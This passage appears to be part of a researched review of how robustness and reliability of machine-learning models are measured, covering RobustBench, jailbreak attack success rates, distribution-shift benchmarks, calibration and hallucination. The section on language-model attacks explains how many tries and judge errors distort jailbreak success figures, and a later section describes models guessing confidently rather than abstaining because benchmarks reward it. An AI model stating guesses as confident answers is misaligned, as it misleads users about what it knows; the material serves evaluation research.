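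Brau and colleagues favour networks whose design limits how fast their outputs can change. If a network's scores can't move by more than $L$ for each unit of change in the input, its certified L2 radius is the top score's lead over the second, divided by $\sqrt{2}L$. With $L$ = 1 and a lead of 1.4, the radius is 0.99. This certificate holds with certainty and takes a single run of the network. Ordinary networks have such a limit too, but the quick way to estimate it gives an $L$ so large that the radius is almost useless. Developers therefore have to build the limit in from the start and train the network to produce large leads while keeping it accurate.

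### Why early defences looked better than they were

Most defences come with no certificate, so the evidence for their robustness depends on how strong the tested attacks were. This includes adversarial training, the most successful of these defences, which trains a network on attacked images as well as ordinary ones. Brau and colleagues describe a recurring pattern in the field's history, in which researchers showed that a new defence worked against known attacks and others then weakened it with a stronger attack, or just a better-tuned one. The first results were valid upper bounds on robustness, but some were far above the true value.

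Some defences failed because they hid errors from the attack's search instead of removing them. The best way to detect this is an adaptive evaluation, in which testers design an attack for the particular defence. An adaptive evaluation takes a lot of time and its result depends on the testers' skill, so it is a poor basis for ranking dozens of defences.

AutoAttack is a standard alternative, a fixed set of four attacks that needs no tuning for each model. According to *RobustBench*, the paper behind the leaderboard, AutoAttack produced lower robust accuracies than the original publications reported in almost all cases. In an example from the project's documentation, reproduced on Ecosyste.ms' *robustbench* page, a defended classifier labels 46 of 50 images correctly. A simple attack leaves 29 correct and two of AutoAttack's four attacks leave 26, so the same classifier's estimated robust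 accuracy falls from 58% to 52%.

RobustBench accepts only defences that a standard test can evaluate fairly. They must give an attack usable information about which direction to search, contain no randomness, and not run an optimisation procedure for each prediction. As written, the rule against randomness also excludes randomised smoothing, although the documentation acknowledges that this method has a real guarantee of robustness.

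Even within these limits, AutoAttack can overestimate robustness, so the leaderboard ranks models by their lowest accuracy from any accepted test. One model, MeanSparse, scores 75.28% under AutoAttack but 73.10% under a further test, which moves it from first place to second. Another falls from 71.28% to 64.20%. The five published defences at the bottom of the CIFAR-10 table have robust accuracies of 7.40%, 1.35%, 0.28%, 0.26% and 0.00%, compared with 0.0% for an ordinary network with no defence. Three of the five appeared at leading conferences in 2019 and 2020.

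### Scores on RobustBench

In April 2026, the leading CIFAR-10 model under the 8-level threat model had a robust accuracy of 73.71% and classified 93.68% of unaltered images correctly. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues trained it with 300 million synthetic images in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024). The table's oldest entry, from 2018, has a robust accuracy of 44.04%. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the leading model reaches 42.66%.

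These scores have hardly moved since 2024. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still listed the same CIFAR-10 leader in June 2026, and the 98 defended models that *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) took from the table in July all date from 2018 to 2024. The pause may partly reflect researchers moving on to other problems, so it isn't good evidence of a technical limit.

Bunzel also calculated how much the defences reduced ordinary accuracy, which papers on robustness rarely report. The table gives averages over every listed model, in per cent. The last column compares defended models with undefended ones of exactly the same architecture, where Bunzel could find a published figure.

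| Images and threat model | Models | Accuracy on unaltered images | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Accuracy lost to the defence (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L∞ = 8/255 | 98 | 87.5 | 53.4 | 7.9 |
| CIFAR-10, L2 = 0.5 | 20 | 91.8 | 76.4 | 4.0 |
| CIFAR-100, L∞ = 8/255 | 38 | 66.6 | 32.1 | 14.0 |
| ImageNet, L∞ = 4/255 | 30 | 73.1 | 46.7 | 8.5 |

The averages include old and failed defences, so they understate what the best models can do. The first two rows use the same photographs, but their average accuracy under attack differs by 23 points, partly because the 0.5 limit makes attacks weaker and partly because the rows cover different models.

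Small differences in rank deserve little weight. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* tested models on a quarter of the images to save computing time, and its scores were about half a point higher than the leaderboard's, while only 0.42 points separate ninth place from tenth.

### Are small pixel changes the right threat?

Bartoldson and colleagues, whose model leads the table, think the test is flawed. They trained networks of different sizes on different amounts of data, fitted a curve to the results, and predicted that robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 would level off near 90%. They then showed people some of the attacked images that had fooled their best model, and estimated from this small study that people would also score about 90%, because roughly one attacked image in ten no longer looks like its original label. If an attack changes a horse so much that nobody would call it a horse, "horse"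 is still the only right answer under the definition of robust accuracy. The realistic maximum is therefore about 90%, and their model's 73.71% is about four-fifths of it. Reaching human performance by scale alone would take roughly 10³⁰ operations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 high-end chips.

Real attackers also have no reason to keep their changes small. Ben Braiek and Khomh contrast slight distortions of a face image with the addition of sunglasses, which is plainly visible and changes pixels by more than a limit of 8 levels allows. In *Position*, Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) extend the criticism to certificates, arguing that certified robustness doesn't yet make a model secure and that the word "guaranteed" can create a risk if users expect more protection than the proof gives.

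RobustBench answers that research on small changes has proved useful in other areas, such as interpretability and adapting models to new tasks. Whether the robustness itself carries over is less clear, since three defended models did much worse than an ordinary one on foggy images in the project's own demonstration. A RobustBench score is strong evidence about worst-case behaviour under one exact rule, but it is little help in judging whether a determined person could fool a deployed system.

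### Attack success rates for language models

For language models, no agreed distance separates a small change to a request from a large one. Testers usually look for cases where the model complies with a request that its developer wanted it to refuse, and this kind of failure is harder to define than a wrong label. They start with a set of harmful requests, apply an attack to each, and report the attack success rate, which is the share of requests for which they count the attack as successful.

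Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that many comparisons of attack success rates don't support the conclusions people draw from them. They say that a threat model for a language model needs three parts: a criterion for success, a description of the kinds of request that matter, and the conditions of the attack, including the attacker's information and resources. Two rates are comparable only if they estimate quantities worth comparing and each test measures its quantity accurately.

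A low attack success rate, like high accuracy on attacked images, shows only that these attacks failed with this much effort. The rate can also overstate a model's vulnerability if testers count harmless responses as successes, a problem that tests on labelled photographs don't have.

### How many tries does the attacker get?

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so an attack that fails once may succeed later. If each try has an independent probability $p$ of success, the probability of at least one success in $K$ tries is

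$$1 - (1 - p)^K$$

An attack with a 1% chance of success per try has a 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 independent tries, and a 98% chance in 392. Testers can therefore report a success rate of 1% or 98% for the same attack on the same model, depending on how many tries they allow.

Huang and colleagues reported a success rate of 89% for their own method and 31% for an existing one. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that the first rate allowed 392 responses per request and selected the most promising, while the second allowed one. The new method may still be better, but this comparison can't establish that. Chouldechova and colleagues compare the mistake to judging a new medical treatment by two-year survival and the old one by three-year survival. When they allowed 50 tries for each unaltered request on one older model, the success rate came close to that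 of the best published attack, though the two tests used different judges.

Putting an average one-try rate into the formula can give the wrong rate for many tries, because the result also depends on how the chance of success varies between requests. Suppose attacks on two models each have an average one-try success rate of 1% over 100 requests. On the first model, every request has a 1% chance of success, while on the second, one request always succeeds and the other 99 never do. After 100 tries per request, the expected success rate is 63% for the first model and still 1% for the second. Chouldechova and colleagues found a milder version of this in their tests. The one-try rate stayed around 20% across most of a model's settings, but the rate over 49 tries varied with the setting because the chance of success was spread differently over the requests.

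A one-try rate is more useful for a service that blocks users after a single suspicious request, and a rate over many tries is more useful for one that lets people keep trying.

### Who decides that an attack succeeded?

People can read every response, but large tests usually leave the decision to a program, often another language model. Suppose the true success rate is α. If the judge recognises a share TPR of the real successes and wrongly counts a share FPR of the failures, the expected result for one try is

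$$\text{measured rate} = \text{TPR} \times \alpha + \text{FPR} \times (1 - \alpha)$$

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which attacks on two models have the same true success rate of 50%, and the judge is 80% accurate on each model. Out of 100 responses from the first model, the judge correctly counts 38 of the 50 real successes and wrongly counts 8 failures as successes, for a measured rate of 46%. For the second model, it correctly counts 45 successes and wrongly counts 15 failures, for a measured rate of 60%. The second model looks considerably less safe, although only the judge's mistakes differ.

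Testers who know these error rates can correct for them. For the first model, (0.46 − 0.16)/(0.76 − 0.16) recovers the true rate of 0.5. This requires checking the judge separately on each model and each attack, and few studies report such checks. Andriushchenko and colleagues noticed that their judges often misclassified one kind of safe response from Claude 2.1 as harmful, but rarely did so for other models.

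The judge's errors affect the measured failure rate much more when the attacker gets many attempts at each request. If a judge wrongly marks 1% of harmless responses as harmful, and its mistakes are independent, a model that never gives a harmful response will appear to fail on about 63% of requests after 100 attempts at each.

An accurate judge also needs a clear criterion, which many studies don't state. Most treat any compliance with a request on the list as a failure, so the result depends on whether the requests are harmful. Chu and colleagues wrote 160 requests that were meant to violate companies' usage policies. Depending on the model, 31% to 52% of them succeeded on the first try without any attack. Chouldechova and colleagues read the requests and found that some were innocuous, such as a question about how adult websites charge for subscriptions. They judged that answering the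 ten requests about political activities would clearly break OpenAI's policy in one case, might break it in seven, and wouldn't in two. Chu and colleagues had reported success rates of over 80% in this category for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and presented these successes as violations of an explicit ban.

These examples involve older models, but the arithmetic also applies to new ones. To compare rates from two papers, readers need to know the requests, the number of tries, the rule for combining those tries, and the judge's error rates for each model. Papers often describe the calculation ambiguously or leave it out of their released code. Readers can rarely correct the rates afterwards, because they would need a record of every try.

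## How is robustness to ordinary change measured?

Most changes in the data a model receives come from ordinary events rather than attacks, such as a hospital buying a new scanner, an ecologist moving a wildlife camera, or people starting to write about new subjects. Researchers call the resulting difference between the training data and the data in use a distribution shift. Testers usually measure robustness to ordinary shifts by average accuracy on the changed data, because nobody is choosing the inputs to cause errors. To measure robustness to attack, they instead search for the worst permitted change.

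### A tumour classifier at a new hospital

Koh, Sagawa and colleagues describe a typical case in *WILDS* (2020), in which a classifier decides whether small images of lymph node tissue contain a tumour. The images come from five hospitals, one of which is left out of training. The classifier was right on 93.2% of new images from the training hospitals and 70.3% of images from the hospital left out, when guessing would give 50%. Earlier research suggests that hospitals' images differ mainly because laboratories stain tissue differently, which changes the colours but not the diagnosis.

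The ordinary test score was a poor predictor of accuracy at the new hospital. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained many networks on the same data. Among those that scored 95% on familiar hospitals, accuracy at the new one ranged from about 50% to 95%.

Researchers obtain changed data in three ways. They can alter existing images, as the road-sign testers did with white patches. They can collect a new test set by the same procedure as the old one. Or they can use data from a real change of place, time or population, as with the new hospital. Altered images are the easiest to make and to define exactly, but they may not resemble anything a model will meet in use.

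### Synthetic corruptions

*Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced ImageNet-C, a test made by applying 15 kinds of corruption, including camera noise, blur, snow, fog and JPEG compression, to ImageNet photographs at five levels of severity. Developers are not allowed to train their classifiers on these images, because the test is meant to show how well a classifier works on changes that are new to it.

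Fog hides an object more than a change of brightness does, so raw error rates for different corruptions aren't comparable. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore divide a classifier's errors by those of AlexNet, an early neural network:

$$\text{CE}_c = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{s,c}}$$

Here $E_{s,c}$ is the error rate for corruption $c$ at severity $s$. The mean corruption error is the average over the 15 corruptions. AlexNet scores 100 by definition, and lower is better. ResNet-50, a later network, scored 76.7, with 57 for brightness and 89 for frosted-glass blur. Ben Braiek and Khomh print a different formula, which divides the errors separately at each severity and then adds the ratios, so readers need to check which version a paper used.

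ResNet-50 also makes fewer errors on clean photographs (23.9%, against 43.5% for AlexNet), so its better score doesn't prove that corruption harms it less. A second metric, relative corruption error, subtracts each network's clean error rate before comparing them. Suppose the baseline network errs on 40% of clean images and 80% of foggy ones, and a new network errs on 20% and 64%. The new network's corruption error is 64/80, or 80%, but its relative corruption error is (64 − 20)/(80 − 40), or 110%. It makes fewer mistakes in fog, but fog adds 44 percentage points to its error rate and only 40 to the baseline's. Similarly, Hendrycks and Dietterich found that mean corruption error fell a good deal between AlexNet and ResNet, while relative corruption error hardly changed and may have got slightly worse.

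### The same test, collected again

In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built a test set, ImageNetV2, to find out how classifiers would do on new photographs chosen in the same way as ImageNet's. They took images from Flickr, ImageNet's original source, and paid online workers to pick those that showed a named object. They then selected 10,000 images that workers had picked about as often as the originals.

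Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points. The classifier with the highest original score dropped from 82.9% to 72.2%, and chance could account for only a point or so. The ranking of models barely changed, and each extra point on the old test corresponded to about 1.1 points on the new one. This suggests that the drop didn't come from researchers tuning their models to the old test images over the years. If it had, the newest models, which had gone through the most tuning, should have gained least on the new images.

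Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder. On another version, which they built from the images that workers picked most often, average accuracy was 2.1 points higher than on the original test, instead of 11.8 points lower. The labels were correct in both versions, so a detail of how people filter photographs moved the scores by about 14 points. That is as much as the whole range among the convolutional networks they tested, excluding AlexNet and some networks of similar accuracy.

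Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, traced most of the drop to a statistical error in the matching. Recht and colleagues had asked about ten workers about each image, and by luck, those workers picked some of the chosen Flickr images at a higher rate than a larger group would have. When Engstrom and colleagues asked 40 workers about each image, the workers picked the original images 85.2% of the time on average and the new ones 80.7%. After they corrected for this error, only 3.6 points (± 1.5) of an 11.7-point drop remained unexplained.

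ImageNetV2 is thus weaker evidence than it first seemed that classifiers fail on equally difficult new images. However, *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) cites an experiment in which people seemed to find the old and new images about equally easy. An image may be hard for a classifier for different reasons than it is for a person.

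### Real changes of place, time and population

The simplest metric for a real shift is the drop in accuracy, but this can mislead if the new data are harder for any program. Koh and colleagues give the example of a program that finds heads of wheat in photographs. If it was trained in Europe and does worse in North America, the reason might be that North American wheat grows more densely, which would make the task harder. The better comparison is with a second program that has North American photographs in its training data, tested on the same North American images.

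*WILDS* applies this comparison where there is enough data. It covers ten datasets, six of which appear below with accuracies in per cent.

| Task | What changes | Without the shift | With the shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tumours in tissue images | New hospital | 93.2 | 70.3 |
| Wheat heads in photographs | New countries | 63.3 | 49.6 |
| Land use in satellite images | Later years, worst region | 48.6 | 32.3 |
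| Toxic online comments | Worst demographic group | 92.2 | 56.0 |
| Star ratings from reviews | New reviewers, 10th percentile | 71.9 | 53.8 |
| Code completion | New code repositories | 75.4 | 67.9 |

The rows for comments and reviews compare an average with a score near the bottom of the range, so some gap would appear even without a shift. Koh and colleagues also chose datasets that showed large drops in performance and left out several real shifts that had little effect, so the benchmark can't show how often a change of setting lowers performance.

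They then tried three training methods designed to cope with shifts, which rarely beat standard training. The clear exception was the comments task, where a method that concentrates on the worst-performing group raised accuracy on that group from 56% to 70%. A later version of the benchmark added unlabelled data from the new settings. *Extending the WILDS Benchmark for Unsupervised Adaptation* reports that many methods that use this data did no better than standard training, or did worse.

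Results on the hospital task have since improved greatly. Wizwand's *Medical Image Classification on Camelyon17 OOD WILDS (test)*, a leaderboard compiled from published papers, lists 95.4% for a method from July 2024 and 92.1% for standard training on images altered in ways that suit the task. Developers who know how hospitals' images differ can evidently prepare a classifier for those differences, but this gives less assurance about differences nobody has anticipated. In *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?*, Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2025) report very large gains on benchmarks of this kind from methods that start with a network trained on web-scale data, but they question whether the specialised methods have contributed much to those gains.

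### Effective robustness

A plain drop in accuracy can favour the worse model. Taori and colleagues imagine one classifier that falls from 80% to 75% under a shift and another that falls from 90% to 76%. The classifier that starts at 80% loses much less, but the other is more accurate on both tests. They therefore ask whether a model does better under the shift than its standard score would lead one to expect:

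$$\rho(f) = \text{acc}_2(f) - \beta(\text{acc}_1(f))$$

Here $\text{acc}_1$ is a model's accuracy on the standard test, $\text{acc}_2$ is its accuracy under the shift, and β is a trend fitted to ordinary models. Suppose a model scores 75% on the standard test, and ordinary models with that score get 62% under the shift. If the model gets 66% under the shift, its effective robustness ρ is 66 − 62 = 4 points. A model on the trend line has an effective robustness of zero, however accurate it is.

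A training method can raise effective robustness and still be harmful if it lowers both the standard score and the shifted score. Taori and colleagues therefore also report relative robustness, the change the method produces in accuracy under the shift. If a network scores 66% under the shift with the method and would have scored 67% without it, the relative robustness is −1 point, and a user would be better off without the method.

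A study of 204 ImageNet models under 213 conditions found that most methods intended to improve robustness gave no effective robustness on natural shifts, meaning no accuracy beyond what a model's standard test accuracy would predict. On ImageNetV2, the main exceptions were some models trained on far more data, which gained only about 1 to 2 points. One model trained on 300 million extra images did slightly worse than predicted. Adversarial training, which uses images altered to fool the model, gave an average of 6.7 points of effective robustness to small changes between neighbouring video frames. But the ResNet-50 networks trained this way were on average 8.5 points less accurate on those frames than the same network without adversarial training.

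Synthetic tests predicted these results poorly. Among models with special training or extra data, effective robustness on ImageNetV2 had a correlation of 0.24 with robustness to image corruptions and −0.05 with robustness to attacks. Some individual corruptions predicted natural shifts better than the average across corruptions did. These findings are evidence against using that average as a general robustness score. Methods developed on synthetic changes still helped considerably with one natural shift, from photographs to paintings and sculptures of the same objects.

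### Accuracy on the line

Effective robustness is useful only if ordinary models follow a clear trend, and they often do. Miller and colleagues trained more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour methods to modern networks, and plotted each one's accuracy under a shift against its standard accuracy. The points often fell almost exactly on a straight line when plotted on axes that stretch differences near 0% and 100%. The line accounted for 99.6% of the variation on ImageNetV2 and 98.4% on the satellite images. Changing a network's size, its training time or the amount of training data from the same source moved it along the line but not off it.

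Recht and colleagues offer a simple model of how such a line could arise. Each image has a difficulty and each classifier has a skill level, and the chance of a right answer depends on the gap between them. Making all the images harder by the same amount lowers every classifier's score equally on the rescaled axis. A shift that lowers one classifier's accuracy from 84% to 72% would lower a more skilful one's from 98% to 95%. They don't present this as the true explanation, but it shows that a classifier's accuracy can drop less simply because the classifier is more skilful.

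The best-known exception is the hospital task, where models with the same standard score differed widely. Miller and colleagues also found irregular results for images with added random noise, and on wildlife photographs, networks first trained on ImageNet followed a different line from those trained from scratch. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) reports that the correlation can even become negative, so that models with better standard scores do worse under the shift. This can happen when the training data are noisy and contain many irrelevant features.

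A more basic objection, made by Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, is that the line is so common because popular benchmarks don't contain shifts that make shortcuts harmful. Shortcuts are spurious correlations that classifiers often rely on, patterns that hold in the training data but not elsewhere, such as water appearing around ships. Relying on them should raise the standard score and lower the score under a shift, which would break the linear relation between the two scores. If the objection is right, a model that does well on these benchmarks may still fail where its shortcuts stop working.

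Averages can hide the same problem. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, searched shifted test sets for groups of examples on which the line breaks down. According to MIT EECS's *Why it’s critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*, some of the best chest X-ray models at one hospital were the worst on up to 75% of patients at another, although their average there was high. Suppose model A gets 80% right on three-quarters of the new patients and 96% on the rest, while model B gets 82% and 70%. Model A has the higher average, 84% against 79%, even though model B is more accurate for most patients. The method looks for examples that break the pattern, so it would probably find a few in any dataset, but a group that includes most of the patients is much harder to dismiss.

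### Is a better model a more robust one?

Recht and colleagues wrote that robustness improves with accuracy, because more accurate models lost less accuracy on the new test sets. A year later, three of the same researchers joined Taori in proposing a different definition, effective robustness, which measures how much more accurate a model is on a new test set than its accuracy on the original predicts. By this definition, the same measurements give those models a score of about zero, because their accuracy on the new test sets was close to the prediction.

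For a hospital choosing a classifier, accuracy on its own patients matters most, and a model that is simply better overall is a good choice. Researchers use effective robustness to test whether a training method does more than raise the standard score. The measure's weakness is that it depends on which models set the trend. On the wildlife photographs, a network could lie above the line for models trained from scratch but exactly on the line for models pretrained on ImageNet.

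### Why shift is hard to define for language models

Measuring effective robustness also requires a standard test from the same source as the training data. For an ImageNet classifier, that is the original test set. Developers train large language models on huge amounts of text, much of it from the web, and rarely publish the full dataset, so outsiders can't tell which tests resemble the training data and which are shifted from it.

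The training data may also include the test questions, a problem called contamination. Suppose a model can answer 70% of questions it has never seen, but has memorised the answers to a fifth of a public benchmark. It will score 0.2 × 100% + 0.8 × 70% = 76% on the benchmark and 70% on equally difficult new questions. Memorisation alone causes this six-point drop, but testers could mistake it for poor robustness to a shift in the questions. If the training data instead included questions from the supposedly shifted test, the model would look more robust than it is. Testers can write new questions after a model's training has ended, but then they have to show that the new questions are as hard as the old ones, and matching difficulty was hard even for test sets of photographs.

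In Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications*, Salaudeen points to critical uses in which models still need protection against spurious correlations. Salaudeen disputes some researchers' assumption that training on enough data solves the problem because little in the world would then be new to the model. Standard tests may miss failures caused by these correlations. In *Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Prediction Shortcuts?*, Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025) challenge the assumption that results on datasets that differ from the training data reflect how question-answering models could fail in use. They compare those results with shortcuts that researchers had already documented.

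### Rewording the question

Researchers can test robustness without knowing what was in a model's training data by comparing its results on two versions of the same prompt. If a paraphrase, a different layout or a new order of the answer options changes the result, the model is sensitive to something that shouldn't matter. *A Single Character can Make or Break Your LLM Evals* (2025) cites earlier work in which formatting alone changed scores by up to 76 points on some tasks. *When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare* (2026) reviews evidence that the order of options can change a model's answers, and that even strong open models do much worse on the least favourable of several equivalent prompts. Researchers often can't predict which prompt will be the worst.

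Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, suspected that much of this sensitivity came from the scoring. They gave seven language models questions from six benchmarks, using 12 prompt templates that varied the instructions and answer format but not the content of the task. They scored the models with traditional, rigid methods. For multiple-choice questions, for example, these methods compare the probabilities that the model assigns to the listed options and don't use a written answer. They also had another language model read each answer and judge whether it meant the same as the correct one.

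On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, the accuracy of Google's Gemma-2 ranged from 25% to 90% across prompt templates under traditional scoring, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When a judge model scored the answers, the standard deviation was half a point. The average correlation between rankings of four open models under different templates also rose from 0.30 to 0.92, where 1 means the same order every time. For mathematics problems, the traditional scoring program already recognised equivalent expressions, and the two methods gave similarly stable results.

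This is good evidence that some reports of extreme sensitivity reflected the scoring program more than the model. But the result is less complete than the ARC figures suggest. On GPQA Diamond, a harder set of science questions, the correlation for the same four models rose only from 0.15 to 0.50. Hua and colleagues also didn't vary the order of the options, and the models they tested are now well behind the best. *There Is No Neutral Harness* (2026) still attributes modern leaderboards' results to questions whose outcome depends on how testers configure the test.

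Average accuracy can also stay the same while individual answers change. If one wording causes errors on five questions and another on five different ones, accuracy is the same for both. Hua and colleagues had people check the answers to 50 questions from each benchmark under all 12 templates. Overall, 73% of questions got the same verdict under every template, right or wrong. For Gemma-2 on GPQA Diamond the figure was 52%, so on 24 of the 50 questions at least one template changed whether the answer was correct. Hua and colleagues take the agreement as a sign that wording has little effect, which is reasonable for comparing benchmark scores. But a person who asks one of those 24 questions could get a right or a wrong answer depending on the wording.

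## Which numbers describe how reliable a model is?

Researchers measure a model's reliability by how well its confidence matches its results, how often it declines to answer, how often it succeeds on repeated runs, and how long it works before it fails. These measures apply to almost any model. Users can't tell from an accuracy score which answers to trust, or whether a task that worked today will work again tomorrow. A model can do well on one measure of reliability and badly on another.

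### Calibration and discrimination

Testers can get a model's confidence in an answer from the probabilities it assigns to the possible answers, or by asking it for a percentage. A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct. The usual measure is expected calibration error (ECE). Testers sort $n$ answers into $M$ groups by confidence, and compare average confidence with accuracy in each group:

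$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{n_m}{n}\,\big|\text{accuracy}_m - \text{confidence}_m\big|$$

Suppose a model answers 60 questions with 90% confidence and gets 48 right (80%), and answers 40 with 60% confidence and gets 26 right (65%). The expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.08. If the tester puts all 100 answers in one group, average confidence is 78% and accuracy is 74%, so the ECE halves to 0.04. Overconfidence on the first 60 questions partly cancels underconfidence on the rest. Two ECE figures are therefore hard to compare unless the testers grouped the answers the same way.

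A model that states 70% confidence on every question, and is right on 70 of 100, has an ECE of zero, but its confidence doesn't help identify the 30 wrong answers. That requires discrimination, the ability to give right answers higher confidence than wrong ones. The usual measure is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. An AUROC of 0.5 means no discrimination, and 1 means perfect discrimination.

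The Brier score depends on both calibration and discrimination. It is the average squared difference between the confidence $p_i$ and the result $y_i$, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so lower is better:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i - y_i)^2$$

The table compares three hypothetical models that each get 70 of 100 questions right.

| Stated confidence | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
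|---|---|---|---|
| A: 70% on every question | 0 | 0.21 | 0.50 |
| B: 90% on 60 questions (54 right), 40% on the other 40 (16 right) | 0 | 0.15 | 0.79 |
| C: 99% on all its right answers, 90% on all its wrong ones | 0.28 | 0.24 | 1.00 |

Model C has the worst ECE and Brier score, but a user who discarded every answer below 95% confidence would keep 70 answers, all correct. Its developers could also repair its calibration by rescaling its confidence percentages. Rescaling would not help model A, because it gives every answer the same confidence. Pan and colleagues recommend measuring both properties when a confidence threshold decides whether a system acts, abstains or hands the case to a person.

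Language models can be well calibrated early in training and less so later. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) reprints OpenAI's results for GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions. GPT-4's probabilities closely matched its accuracy after pretraining, when a model learns to predict text, but matched it less closely after reinforcement learning. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-level questions, every reported accuracy was below 30% in mid-2025, and most models had calibration errors above 70%. Because the models got so few answers right, errors that large can only come from overconfidence.

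In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, a later version of their argument, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) warn against using calibration error to measure false statements. They point out that a model that always states 0% confidence has a calibration error of zero if it is always wrong and 100% if it is always right.

### Accuracy and coverage

A model can also abstain, for example by answering "I don't know". Coverage is the share of questions it answers. If model B answered only when its confidence was 90%, its coverage would be 60%, and its accuracy on the questions it answered would rise from 70% to 90%. Model A can't raise its accuracy this way because it has no basis for declining one question rather than another. *When Should LLMs Abstain?* (2026) treats abstention as a decision and does not count lower coverage as a failure without also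 reporting the error rate.

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a web article about the 2025 paper, gives an example from SimpleQA, a test of 4,326 short factual questions. The figures are percentages, and the last column can be calculated from the others.

| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer | Accuracy when it answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22 | 26 | 52 | 46 |
| o4-mini (older) | 24 | 75 | 1 | 24 |

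The older model wins by 2 points on ordinary accuracy, even though it gives almost three times as many wrong answers.

### Do test scores reward guessing?

A hallucination is a plausible falsehood that a language model states with confidence. Kalai and colleagues begin their explanation of hallucinations with pretraining. Some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern, so a model can't work out the ones it hasn't seen. The researchers prove that a calibrated model will get some of these facts wrong even if its training text has no errors. The error rate should be at least roughly the share of such facts that appear only once in the text. If 20% of birthdays appear only once, the model should be wrong about at least roughly 20% of birthdays.

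Later training could teach the model to say "I don't know" instead of guessing, but most benchmarks discourage this. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) notes that on MMLU, a widely used test with four-option questions, a blind guess earns 0.25 points on average and declining to answer earns nothing. Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten influential benchmarks and found that nine give no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, may score "I don't know" below an answer with factual errors. Developers use these scores to choose between training methods and models, so they tend to select for guessing.

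The standard remedy is to subtract a penalty $L$ for each wrong answer and give zero for abstaining. A model with probability $p$ of being right then gains by answering only if

$$p - L(1-p) > 0, \quad\text{that is, if}\quad p > \frac{L}{1+L}$$

A penalty of 1 sets the threshold at 50%, a penalty of 3 at 75% and a penalty of 9 at 90%. (The 2025 paper misprints the penalty for 75% as 2.) With a penalty of 1, gpt-5-thinking-mini scores 22 − 26 = −4 on SimpleQA and o4-mini scores 24 − 75 = −51. With no penalty, o4-mini ranks higher, but any penalty above about 0.04 puts gpt-5-thinking-mini ahead.

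Kalai and colleagues also want each question to state the penalty for a wrong answer, an approach they call an open rubric. A model could then guess when the penalty is negligible and abstain when it is large. In February 2026 they tried this on SimpleQA with four of the best models at the time. They also tested a simple check against hallucination, in which the model answers twice and abstains if the answers disagree. Each cell below gives the score without the check and then with it. Net score is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong.

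| Model | Accuracy, rule not stated | Net score, rule not stated | Accuracy, rule stated | Net score, rule stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71 → 61 | 43 → 52 | 71 → 73 | 46 → 55 |
| GPT-5 | 49 → 42 | 5 → 28 | 50 → 51 | 18 → 30 |
| Grok 4 | 49 → 36 | 2 → 21 | 49 → 51 | 22 → 26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 → 34 | 7 → 14 | 46 → 47 | 14 → 17 |

With ordinary prompts, the check lowered every model's accuracy but raised every net score, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. Stating the rule removed the loss of accuracy, but this comparison isn't quite fair, because when the prompt told the model to always guess, the check picked the better of the two answers instead of abstaining. The net score favoured the check even when the prompt didn't state the rule, so the penalty alone corrects much of the incentive. Stating the rule also tests whether a model can adjust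 to the stakes. These models couldn't adjust enough. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero without the check, which is worse than answering nothing.

The models' ranking also depends on the measure. GPT-5 was 12 points more accurate than Claude Opus 4.5 with ordinary prompts but had a slightly lower net score, because Claude Opus 4.5 declined about a third of the questions. Kalai and colleagues caution that they didn't design the experiment to compare models. They also concede that real users rarely state a penalty, so ordinary prompts are closer to everyday use.

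### Replies to the incentive argument

Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025), in *Incentives or Ontology?*, argue that hallucination comes from the transformer, the design behind most language models, and that no scoring rule can remove it. A transformer continues text according to statistical associations between words. On their account, it has no representation of its own knowledge, so it produces something plausible where its training data are sparse. It can learn to output "I don't know", but it has no internal basis for deciding when to do so. They propose an external "Licensing Oracle", which checks each claim against a structured store of facts and forces the model to abstain if the claim fails. They report that it prevented all false answers in their tests.

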